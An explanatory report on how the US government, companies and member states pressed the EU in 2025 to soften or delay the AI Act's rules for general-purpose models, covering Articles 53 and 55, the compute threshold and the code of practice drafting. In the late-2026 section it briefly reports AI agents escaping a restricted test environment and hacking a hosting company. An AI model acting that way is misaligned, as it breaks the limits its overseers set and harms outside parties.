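# Pressure to weaken or delay the EU's general-purpose AI rules in 2025

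## What did EU law require of general-purpose AI models?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers any company that puts an AI product on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. One chapter sets rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, and places extra duties on companies whose models are capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

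In 2025, as the duties for these models were about to apply, the US government, AI companies, European industry and some member states pressed the EU to soften or postpone them and other parts of the Act. The EU postponed some of the Act, but by December 2026 the duties for general-purpose models were in force and the EU had taken its first steps to enforce them.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the national governments, then amend and adopt them together. The same process applies to changes to existing laws. When the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, Parliament voted on 16 June for a text it had already agreed with the Council, according to the Council of the EU's note on the vote (2026).

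The European Commission cannot rewrite the Act on its own, but it can change the list of high-risk uses and the threshold above which the strictest rules for models apply. It also writes the guidelines on how to interpret the Act, and it alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It does this work through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has no separate legal standing.

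### Models and high-risk systems

The AI Act covers high-risk AI systems in Chapter III and general-purpose AI models in Chapter V. News reports that the EU has "delayed the AI Act" often conflate the two sets of rules.

A system is a finished product that somebody uses. A model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A system's use determines whether it is high-risk. It may be used in one of eight sensitive areas listed in an annex to the Act, or as a safety part of a product that the EU already regulates, such as a medical device. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, run a risk management system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and register the system in an EU database.

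Chapter V applies to the model itself, regardless of its later use. If a recruitment firm uses another company's large language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Each has its own duties and its own supervisor. "High-risk" and "systemic risk" are separate terms despite the similar wording, and a small CV sorter can be high-risk without containing any general-purpose model.

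| | General-purpose AI models (Chapter V) | High-risk AI systems (Chapter III) |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | The model, whatever its use | A system in a sensitive use, or a safety part of a regulated product |
| Example | The model behind a chatbot | CV-sorting software |
| Who supervises | The Commission, through the AI Office | Mainly national authorities |
| Original start date | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2027 for regulated products |

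The start dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* as it stood before the 2026 amendments. Those amendments moved both high-risk dates but did not change the date for general-purpose models.

### What every provider must do

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. Because this breadth is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions both above and below this threshold.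 For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not count even if its training took ten times that much compute.

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model does not usually become a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it becomes one only when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute.

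Article 53 gives every provider four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for identifying and respecting rights holders' decisions to reserve their works from text and data mining. The fourth duty, the only one that requires publication, is to release a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

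Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, they must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, and they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

Only Article 55 obliges companies to check whether their models are dangerous and to act if they are, and it applies only to some providers.

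### The extra duties for systemic-risk models

The Act defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole if the harm can spread widely through products built on the model.

The Act places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

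Under *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must do four things in addition to everything in Article 53:

1. Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave badly, and the provider must document the tests.
2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
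3. Keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. National authorities must also hear of them where appropriate.
4. Ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Otherwise the wording is very general. Article 55 does not list the dangers to test for, set a deadline in days for reporting an incident, or specify a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. Other documents determine what counts as "adequate" or "state of the art", which helps explain why companies cared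 so much about the text of those documents.

The European Commission also counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities, and expects the provider to assess and mitigate risks continuously from then on.

### The compute threshold

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if the total compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, because nobody can directly measure before training whether a model will match the most advanced ones.

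For large language models of the common dense transformer type, the Commission's guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and roughly four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

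Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6×10^25 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens). That is 3.6 times the threshold of 10^25, so the presumption applies. The same model would reach the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens. The guidelines allow a provider's estimate to be off by 30% either way, but even the low end here, about 2.5×10^25, is above the threshold.

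Providers may instead estimate compute from hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed used. On the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second, at 50% utilisation), 3.6×10^25 FLOP is roughly 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 12 weeks.

Neither sum is quite complete, because the legal threshold applies to cumulative compute. The provider must also count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. It may leave out the compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and training a larger model whose outputs it used to train a smaller one.

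A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The guidelines expect providers to estimate training compute before a large run starts, since companies allocate compute in advance. A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk, because it considers safeguards part of how providers of systemic-risk models comply.

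Compute is only a stand-in for capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argued that it was the best proxy available before a model's release because it tracks capability, outsiders can verify it, and it helps identify the companies with the most money. But they also found that the link to capability had weakened, partly because newer models gain ability from extra computation while they answer, which training compute doesn't include. They suggested using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

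In April 2026 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* still listed 10^25 as of 27 July 2026. That article requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Raising it would free some companies from the presumption, and probably from the Article 55 duties, without a new law.

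### Codes of practice

The Act words these duties broadly and leaves companies to work out how to meet them. A voluntary code of practice sets out specific measures to help. Until a harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request) replaces the code, a provider that follows an approved code can rely on it to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. A provider that doesn't follow the code has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The EU published its code for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025, after months of disputed drafting.

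### Dates, powers and fines

Under the original timetable, the duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, and models on the market before 2 August 2025 had until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Act's original wording already had enforcement starting later than the duties, so the gap did not result from the lobbying of 2025. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page, that wording applied the Act from 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. Chapter V, which contains the duties, applied a year earlier. So did the chapter on penalties, "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines for providers of general-purpose models. The powers to demand information and test models are in Chapter IX, which was not among the parts that started early, so they also applied from August 2026.

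For a year, companies had legal duties that the Commission could not punish them for ignoring. According to the Commission's guidelines, the duties were still binding. The AI Office also promised that, until August 2026, it would treat companies that had signed the code but not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith.

The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. An updated version of a model from before August 2025 can therefore keep the later 2027 deadline given to older models, unless it comes from a new pre-training run.

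Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, which includes supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model. The Commission must hear the company before fining it and take into account any commitments the company made under a code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

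The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers began, according to lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

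## What did the US government object to?

In 2025 the US government often complained about EU digital regulation, but seldom about the AI Act by name. Its only known direct criticism of the rules for general-purpose AI models was an April letter about the draft code of practice. Its speeches and tariff threats mostly concerned the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and digital services taxes. The DSA makes online platforms deal with illegal content and makes the largest of them limit wider harms, such as disinformation. The DMA bars the largest platforms from practices such as favouring their own services. Some European countries, including France and Italy, levy digital services taxes on the revenue of large online companies.

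| Date in 2025 | US step | Main target | Named the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Vice President Vance's speech in Paris | DSA, EU privacy law, AI regulation in general | Reports differ |
| 21 February | White House memorandum on foreign taxes and rules | Digital services taxes, content rules | No |
| April | US Mission's letter to the Commission | Draft code of practice | Yes |
| 21 August | Joint statement with the EU on trade | "Digital trade barriers" | No |
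| 25 August | President Trump's tariff threat | Digital taxes, digital services and digital markets laws | No |
| 24 November | Offer to link steel tariffs to digital rules | EU digital rules in general | No |

### Vance's speech in Paris

In his first international speech as vice president, at the AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025, JD Vance told heads of state, officials and technology executives that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit in the series. According to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), he set four priorities: to make American AI the standard worldwide, to avoid excessive regulation, to keep AI free of ideological bias, and to have AI benefit workers.

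Vance then criticized foreign governments that were considering "tightening the screws" on US technology companies. He said America "cannot and will not accept that", according to CBS News, and called it a mistake for the other countries too. He complained that the DSA forced American companies to take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He also argued that the compliance costs and fines of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, drove smaller companies out of EU markets.

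Reports differ on whether Vance also criticised the AI Act specifically. Nover (2025), in GZERO Media, listed it with the DSA among the EU laws he attacked. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported specific references only to the DSA and the GDPR, and the passages that other outlets quoted concern those two laws. Vance did warn that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, and his audience would have understood that to include the AI Act, which had started to apply nine days earlier with its bans on certain uses of AI.

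Vance urged listeners to be sceptical when established companies call for safety regulation, because such regulation could help them cement their position, PYMNTS reported from Reuters. This argument bears directly on rules for the most capable models. The US did not sign the summit's declaration, and neither did the UK. According to PBS, the UK said the text lacked clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

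Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, defended the AI Act in her Paris speech as a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, and promised to cut red tape.

### The February memorandum

Ten days after the speech, President Donald Trump made the complaint part of US trade policy. In *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), a memorandum to his senior economic officials, he announced that the US would respond with tariffs and other measures when a foreign government imposed unfair fines, taxes or other burdens on American companies. A burden counted as unfair if it was discriminatory or disproportionate, or if it was designed to transfer funds or intellectual property to the foreign government or its favoured companies.

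His specific instructions were mostly about tax. He told the US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, to decide whether to renew investigations into the digital services taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the UK. These fall under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. He also ordered officials to investigate whether EU or UK measures push US companies to moderate content in ways that undermine free speech, a description that fits the DSA, and to set up a way for American businesses to report foreign taxes and rules that harm them disproportionately.

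The memorandum does not mention the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA, but the White House named the DSA and the DMA in the accompanying fact sheet as laws that would face scrutiny. The memorandum's general wording could still cover the AI Act. Trump told officials to consider foreign rules that might inhibit a US company's growth or make it jeopardise its intellectual property, and an American provider could argue that the AI Act does this by requiring it to give the AI Office technical documentation on its models.

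### The April letter

The US government objected to the code of practice itself in April 2025. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission had been drafting the code since September 2024, and the final version was due on 2 May. The US Mission to the EU, in effect the American embassy to the EU institutions, criticised the third draft in a letter to the Commission and several European governments. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, broke the story for the news service MLex on 25 April, reporting that the US did not want the EU to adopt the code in its current form.

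The US did not publish the letter, so its contents are known only from press reports. MLex saw a detailed US commentary on the code. Politico obtained the letter and quoted from it. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the letter, and its most striking details came from one anonymous source.

The fullest list of demands comes from Bertuzzi (2025), in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*. He described an official démarche, a formal diplomatic representation, in which the US asked the Commission to pause the implementation of the AI Act, or at least to fix the flaws in the code. The US wanted five changes to the code:

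- more flexibility for companies
- less prescriptive measures
- closer alignment with the AI Act
- stronger protection of trade secrets
- a clearer relationship with EU copyright law

The request for a pause went much further than the rest because it concerned the whole Act. Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* reported a slightly different version from an unnamed source, in which the US wanted the EU to put the Act's phased introduction on hold unless it addressed the American concerns. The request does not depend on that source alone, since MLex had seen the US commentary. Both versions suggest that the US would have settled for changes to the code.

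The Mission's legal objection was that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act," according to Politico's *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025). The Mission also echoed the Commission's new emphasis on innovation, arguing that the EU should improve the code "to better enable AI innovation".

The legal complaint mattered because following the code is the simplest way for a provider to show that it complies with the Act. If the drafters added new duties, companies would come under pressure to accept obligations that neither the Parliament nor the Council had voted for. But the Act's wording is so general that almost any useful code has to include details the Act leaves out. Article 55, for example, requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify who should do it, so a measure on testing by outside experts could be an addition to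 the law or a reasonable way of applying it.

Haeck reported that the letter echoed objections from US technology companies and their lobby groups, which give some idea of the provisions at stake. An executive at Alphabet, Google's parent company, had said in February that the draft went too far on copyright and third-party testing. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had called the code "unworkable and infeasible" and said that Meta would not sign it as it stood. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli reported in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* that Kaplan also said at the same event that Meta would make sure the Trump administration understood its experience. This is good evidence that Meta intended to take its complaints to the US government, but it doesn't establish how much any company contributed to the letter.

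The Commission publicly played down the letter. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had arrived, and the US offered EU officials further explanation from its technical experts. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* gave the Commission's position in its headline, but noted that the code's publication might be delayed.

The code missed its 2 May deadline, and people gave different reasons. An AI Office official told Euronews that participants had asked for longer consultations, while the technology lobby group CCIA blamed months of debate over proposals outside the Act's scope. The official also saw no change in how American companies behaved after Trump took office, and called them "very proactive" in the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The letter became public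 only a week before the deadline, after most of the drafting, so it was probably not the only cause of the delay.

The Commission also refused a pause in July 2025, when large technology companies were asking for a delay. Regnier said there would be no "stop the clock", no grace period and no pause (quoted in Lewis Silkin, 2025). The code came out on 10 July with changes from the third draft.

Some members of the European Parliament feared the drafters had started to give way before the letter arrived. In March, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, was the first signatory of a protest against the weakening of the code. He told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the weakening. After the letter, he said the code should not be "designed primarily to make AI model providers happy".

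### The trade threats

The tariff dispute ran alongside the argument over the code but largely concerned other laws. On 21 August 2025 the EU and the US published a joint statement on the trade deal that von der Leyen and Trump had reached in July. The US capped its tariffs on most EU goods at 15% but kept a 50% tariff on steel and aluminium. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would charge companies such as Netflix for the traffic they send over telecoms networks. The statement's main reference to AI was the EU's plan to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It did not mention the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA, and the Commission maintained that its digital laws had never been part of the deal.

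Four days later Trump threatened on Truth Social to impose "substantial additional tariffs" on countries that kept digital taxes, digital services legislation or digital markets regulations. He also threatened to restrict their access to American chips. He did not name the EU, but the wording closely matches the titles of the DSA and the DMA. The Commission answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. On 5 September, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under the EU's ordinary competition rules for abusing its position in online advertising, Trump threatened a section 301 case.

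Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told EU trade ministers in Brussels on 24 November that the US could settle the steel and aluminium dispute if the EU found a more balanced approach to its digital rules. He also wanted the EU to close its outstanding competition and platform-law cases against American technology companies. Five days earlier the Commission had proposed the digital omnibus, which included a delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, but Lutnick's offer was not about those rules. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition policy, called the American approach blackmail.

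On 16 December the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies in retaliation for EU lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives. It named possible targets, including the software company SAP, the streaming service Spotify and Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose AI models. It did not name the AI Act.

### The American case and the European reply

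The US government objected to the AI Act in speeches, letters and threats, but never published a full case against it. Its main objections were to the Act's cost, its uneven effect on American companies, and foreign control over American technology.

Vance's main example of the cost of regulation was the GDPR, which he said burdened small companies most. That concern does not fit the AI Act's strictest duties well, because Article 55 applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, and a company that can afford more than 10^25 FLOP for a training run is not small. Vance's warning about incumbents would also suggest that established companies asked the EU for stricter rules, but they did not, and Meta and Google were among the code's critics. The cost argument is stronger when applied to uncertainty. The Act leaves terms such as "state of the art" and "adequate" undefined, so a company can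 pay a large fine for guessing wrong.

The Commission answered that the code reduces this uncertainty. Regnier said signatories would "benefit from increased trust" from the AI Office and have less administrative work. In April 2026, EPIC, an American privacy organisation, and other US civil society groups urged European leaders to hold firm. EPIC (2026) argued that changing rules after their adoption rewards companies that never meant to comply and leaves the others to bear the cost of having complied.

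The complaint about uneven treatment has some factual basis. According to Haeck, the code's success depended on five companies signing it: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. All but Mistral are American. Trump had already called EU technology regulation "a form of taxation" in January 2025. In the week the April letter became public, the Commission fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million under the DMA, and a White House spokesman called the fines "economic extortion". Americans could reasonably see the AI Act as another European law that mostly burdens American companies.

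The AI Act, however, makes no distinction by nationality, and its compute threshold applies to Mistral as well as OpenAI. US companies carry more of the burden because they build more of the largest models. Any safety rule limited to the most capable models, including a US one, would have the same effect. This answers the charge of discrimination but not all of the February memorandum, in which Trump also objected to burdens that were merely "disproportionate".

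The argument about control is harder for the EU to dismiss. Companies usually train one large model and sell it worldwide, so a Commission decision could affect a model that Americans use. The duty to assess systemic risks starts with the main training run, which an American company normally carries out in the US, and fines are calculated on worldwide turnover. The US government cannot remove the EU's duties by deregulating at home. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84* noted that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would not protect US companies from other countries' rules.

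Europeans reply that a company accepts these conditions by choosing to sell in the EU. The Commission can take a model off the EU market but cannot stop its sale in the US. American regulators likewise apply US law to European companies that do business there. Each side claims that its approach will win in the long run. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for defending "permissionless innovation", the principle that companies may release new technology without asking first. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argued that the EU's rules would remain controversial while many countries moved away from hard regulation, but would offer vital lessons for governing AI elsewhere.

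The underlying disagreement is over whether AI providers should have to look for dangers before anyone has been hurt. Article 55 requires them to, and the Trump administration regarded such precaution as a cost with no proven benefit. Events in 2026 added evidence for the precautionary argument.

### The US position in late 2026

In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that competition did not justify recklessness and that companies would need government help with international coordination. Trump answered on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and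 claimed that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

This was a change from 2025, when the US government had repeated the industry's complaints about the EU. Now the heads of leading US AI companies were asking for more government oversight than Trump would accept. They were not asking for the AI Act, however, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, still supported Trump and considered the risks overblown.

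Two weeks later Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
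2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Parts of the accord resemble Article 55, and it goes into more detail on boards and auditors. But it created no legal duties, whereas the EU can fine a company that neglects its Article 55 duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Its signatories left open whether governments should eventually write its measures into law, and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices.

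In early October Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, acknowledged that Washington opposed international regulation because it feared it would harm innovation. She promised to keep seeking an international agreement anyway, and argued that regulation builds the trust that innovation needs. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also noted that the EU had backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

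The American midterm elections in November gave Brussels some hope. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a subsequent Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push for a global pact. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI governance with Congress, though she expected it to take time. Virkkunen was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The main obstacle remained, since Trump still conducted US foreign policy and could veto bills.

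## How did the code of practice change while it was being drafted?

The code became less demanding as the drafting went on, and most of the cuts came before the US letter of April 2025. In the third draft, of 11 March, the drafters shortened the list of risks that every signatory must assess, loosened the rules on outside evaluation and limited what companies must publish. Between March and the final text of 10 July, they turned a promise to protect whistleblowers into an example of good practice, but they also restored part of what they had cut on fundamental rights and made some reporting duties stricter.

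### How the drafting worked

The 13 experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, which apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, and wrote what became the Safety and Security chapter for systemic-risk models. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office chose the experts partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests.

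More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They included AI companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. The drafters received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They held separate workshops for providers.

The first draft came out in November 2024 and the second in December. The third was due in the week of 17 February 2025 but did not appear until 11 March, as Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. The drafters missed the 2 May deadline, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July.

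The US letter arrived in the four months between the third draft and the final text, when the drafters published no other version. Anything already in the third draft therefore came before the letter. The documents don't show whether the drafters made the changes that appear only in the final text before or after the letter arrived. Vance had already expressed American displeasure in his Paris speech, a month before the third draft.

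### From 16 commitments to ten

The table shows how the rules for systemic-risk models changed. The middle column covers changes from the second draft to the third, and the right-hand column covers changes from the third draft to the final chapter.

| Subject | By 11 March 2025, before the US letter | By 10 July 2025, after the US letter |
|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | Weaker: discrimination left the compulsory list | Stronger: signatories must at least consider risks to fundamental rights |
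| Outside evaluation | Weaker: a grace period and a new exemption | Mostly reworded |
| Whistleblowers | Mostly reworded: a short promise not to retaliate | Weaker: the promise became an example |
| Public disclosure | Weaker: only where needed to deal with a risk | Weaker: summaries are enough, and some models are exempt |
| Number of commitments | 16 | 10, mostly reworded through mergers |
| Smaller companies | Slightly weaker: governance rules adapted to company size | Weaker: some relief for mid-sized companies too |

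The drafters reduced the number of commitments from 16 to ten mostly by merging them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has one commitment that covers writing, applying and reviewing a company's safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risks. The third draft had three commitments for these steps. The drafters also combined record-keeping with publication, and moved outside evaluation into an appendix that signatories must still follow. Only the promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers became optional.

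In March, the drafters removed the "key performance indicators" that accompanied the commitments in the second draft. Some participants had read these indicators as compulsory, which the drafters said they had never intended.

### Discrimination and other fundamental-rights risks

The list of compulsory risks caused the sharpest dispute, because a company that leaves a risk off its list doesn't have to test for it. According to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*, the first draft told signatories to base their assessments on a list that included cyber offences, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control over powerful autonomous models, large-scale manipulation or disinformation, and large-scale discrimination. Fortune found that the second draft no longer named disinformation. It still listed large-scale discrimination,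 and manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, for example by interfering in elections.

Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, was still dissatisfied with the second draft. On 17 February he told a parliamentary committee that it lacked mandatory assessments of fundamental rights and environmental impacts, according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter 24 February 2025* (2025).

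In the third draft, the drafters cut the compulsory list to four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They moved the others to a second list "for potential consideration", which included discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, the environment, financial stability and democratic processes. Signatories had to assess a risk on this list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". The drafters said that some of the risks they had removed were serious, but that the GDPR, the DSA, the DMA and other parts of the AI Act dealt with them better.

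Civil society groups objected within a week. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act itself gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risks. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society participants argued that the change also weakened other parts of the code. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified, and a provider could argue that it did not have to tell companies building on its model about risks it had not selected.

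On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament from four political groups, including the centre-right. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had led the negotiations for the Council during Spain's presidency. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", which they had never intended.

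The letter's signatories made two legal arguments. First, they accused the drafters of confusing the test for classifying a model as a systemic risk, which depends largely on capability, with the rules on which risks its provider must assess. They read the Act as requiring providers to assess a broad range of risks, including those to fundamental rights and society as a whole. Second, they cited judgments of the EU's Court of Justice that reserve the essential rules on a subject for the legislature, and argued that a code therefore could not narrow what the Parliament and the Council had agreed. They asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

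"Entirely voluntary" was a slight exaggeration, since a signatory still had to assess any of the other risks that met the conditions. But the drafters had encouraged this reading by describing them in a note as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

The legal question is less clear-cut than the letter suggests. The letter quoted the Act's definition of systemic risk but left out the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Much weaker models can also produce discriminatory output, so a strict reader could conclude that discrimination is not specific to the most capable models. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and recital 110 mentions discrimination and disinformation. Recitals are part of a law's introduction and explain the law without imposing duties. The lawmakers therefore had better evidence of what the legislators meant,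 while the drafters could rely on a phrase in the binding text.

Schaake replied that the drafters looked forward to engaging with everyone as they wrote the final version, and a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would not take a position until that version was finished. Benifei had met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and told Fortune he thought they had considered the issues.

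The final text moved partway towards the lawmakers' position. It keeps the four compulsory risks, but signatories must now also list other risks that could be systemic. They must start from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, and draw on examples such as non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. The drafters added new examples, including public mental health and the concentration of power. Signatories must then analyse the risks they have listed, decide which are systemic, and describe this process in the report they file with the AI Office on each model.

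The drafters also widened the definition of harmful manipulation. In the third draft, it covered people making harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made. The final definition covers the distortion of "human behaviour or beliefs" across large populations and mentions the danger to democratic processes.

The final version's treatment of large-scale discrimination is stronger than the third draft's but weaker than the first draft's, which included it in its list of systemic risks. In the final version, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, so a company can consider discrimination, conclude that it doesn't meet this condition and assess it no further. The company must explain that conclusion to the AI Office, which the third draft did not clearly require.

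### Outside evaluation

Article 55 does not specify who should test a systemic-risk model, and recital 114 mentions internal testing and independent external testing as options. That gave companies such as Alphabet grounds to object to compulsory external testing.

The second draft already required outside assessments before release, with an exception for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. Participants objected that there were too few qualified evaluators, and some worried about trade secrets. The drafters responded in the third draft with several concessions:

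- Companies had until 2 November 2025 before the requirement applied.
- They could turn down any evaluator that did not agree to protect confidential information.
- They could skip the outside assessment for a model derived from one that had already passed the code's risk checks.
- After release, they could give researchers access through an API, a software interface for sending requests to a model, instead of the "non-restrictive access" in the second draft.

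These changes weakened the requirement, but the drafters made all of them before the US letter.

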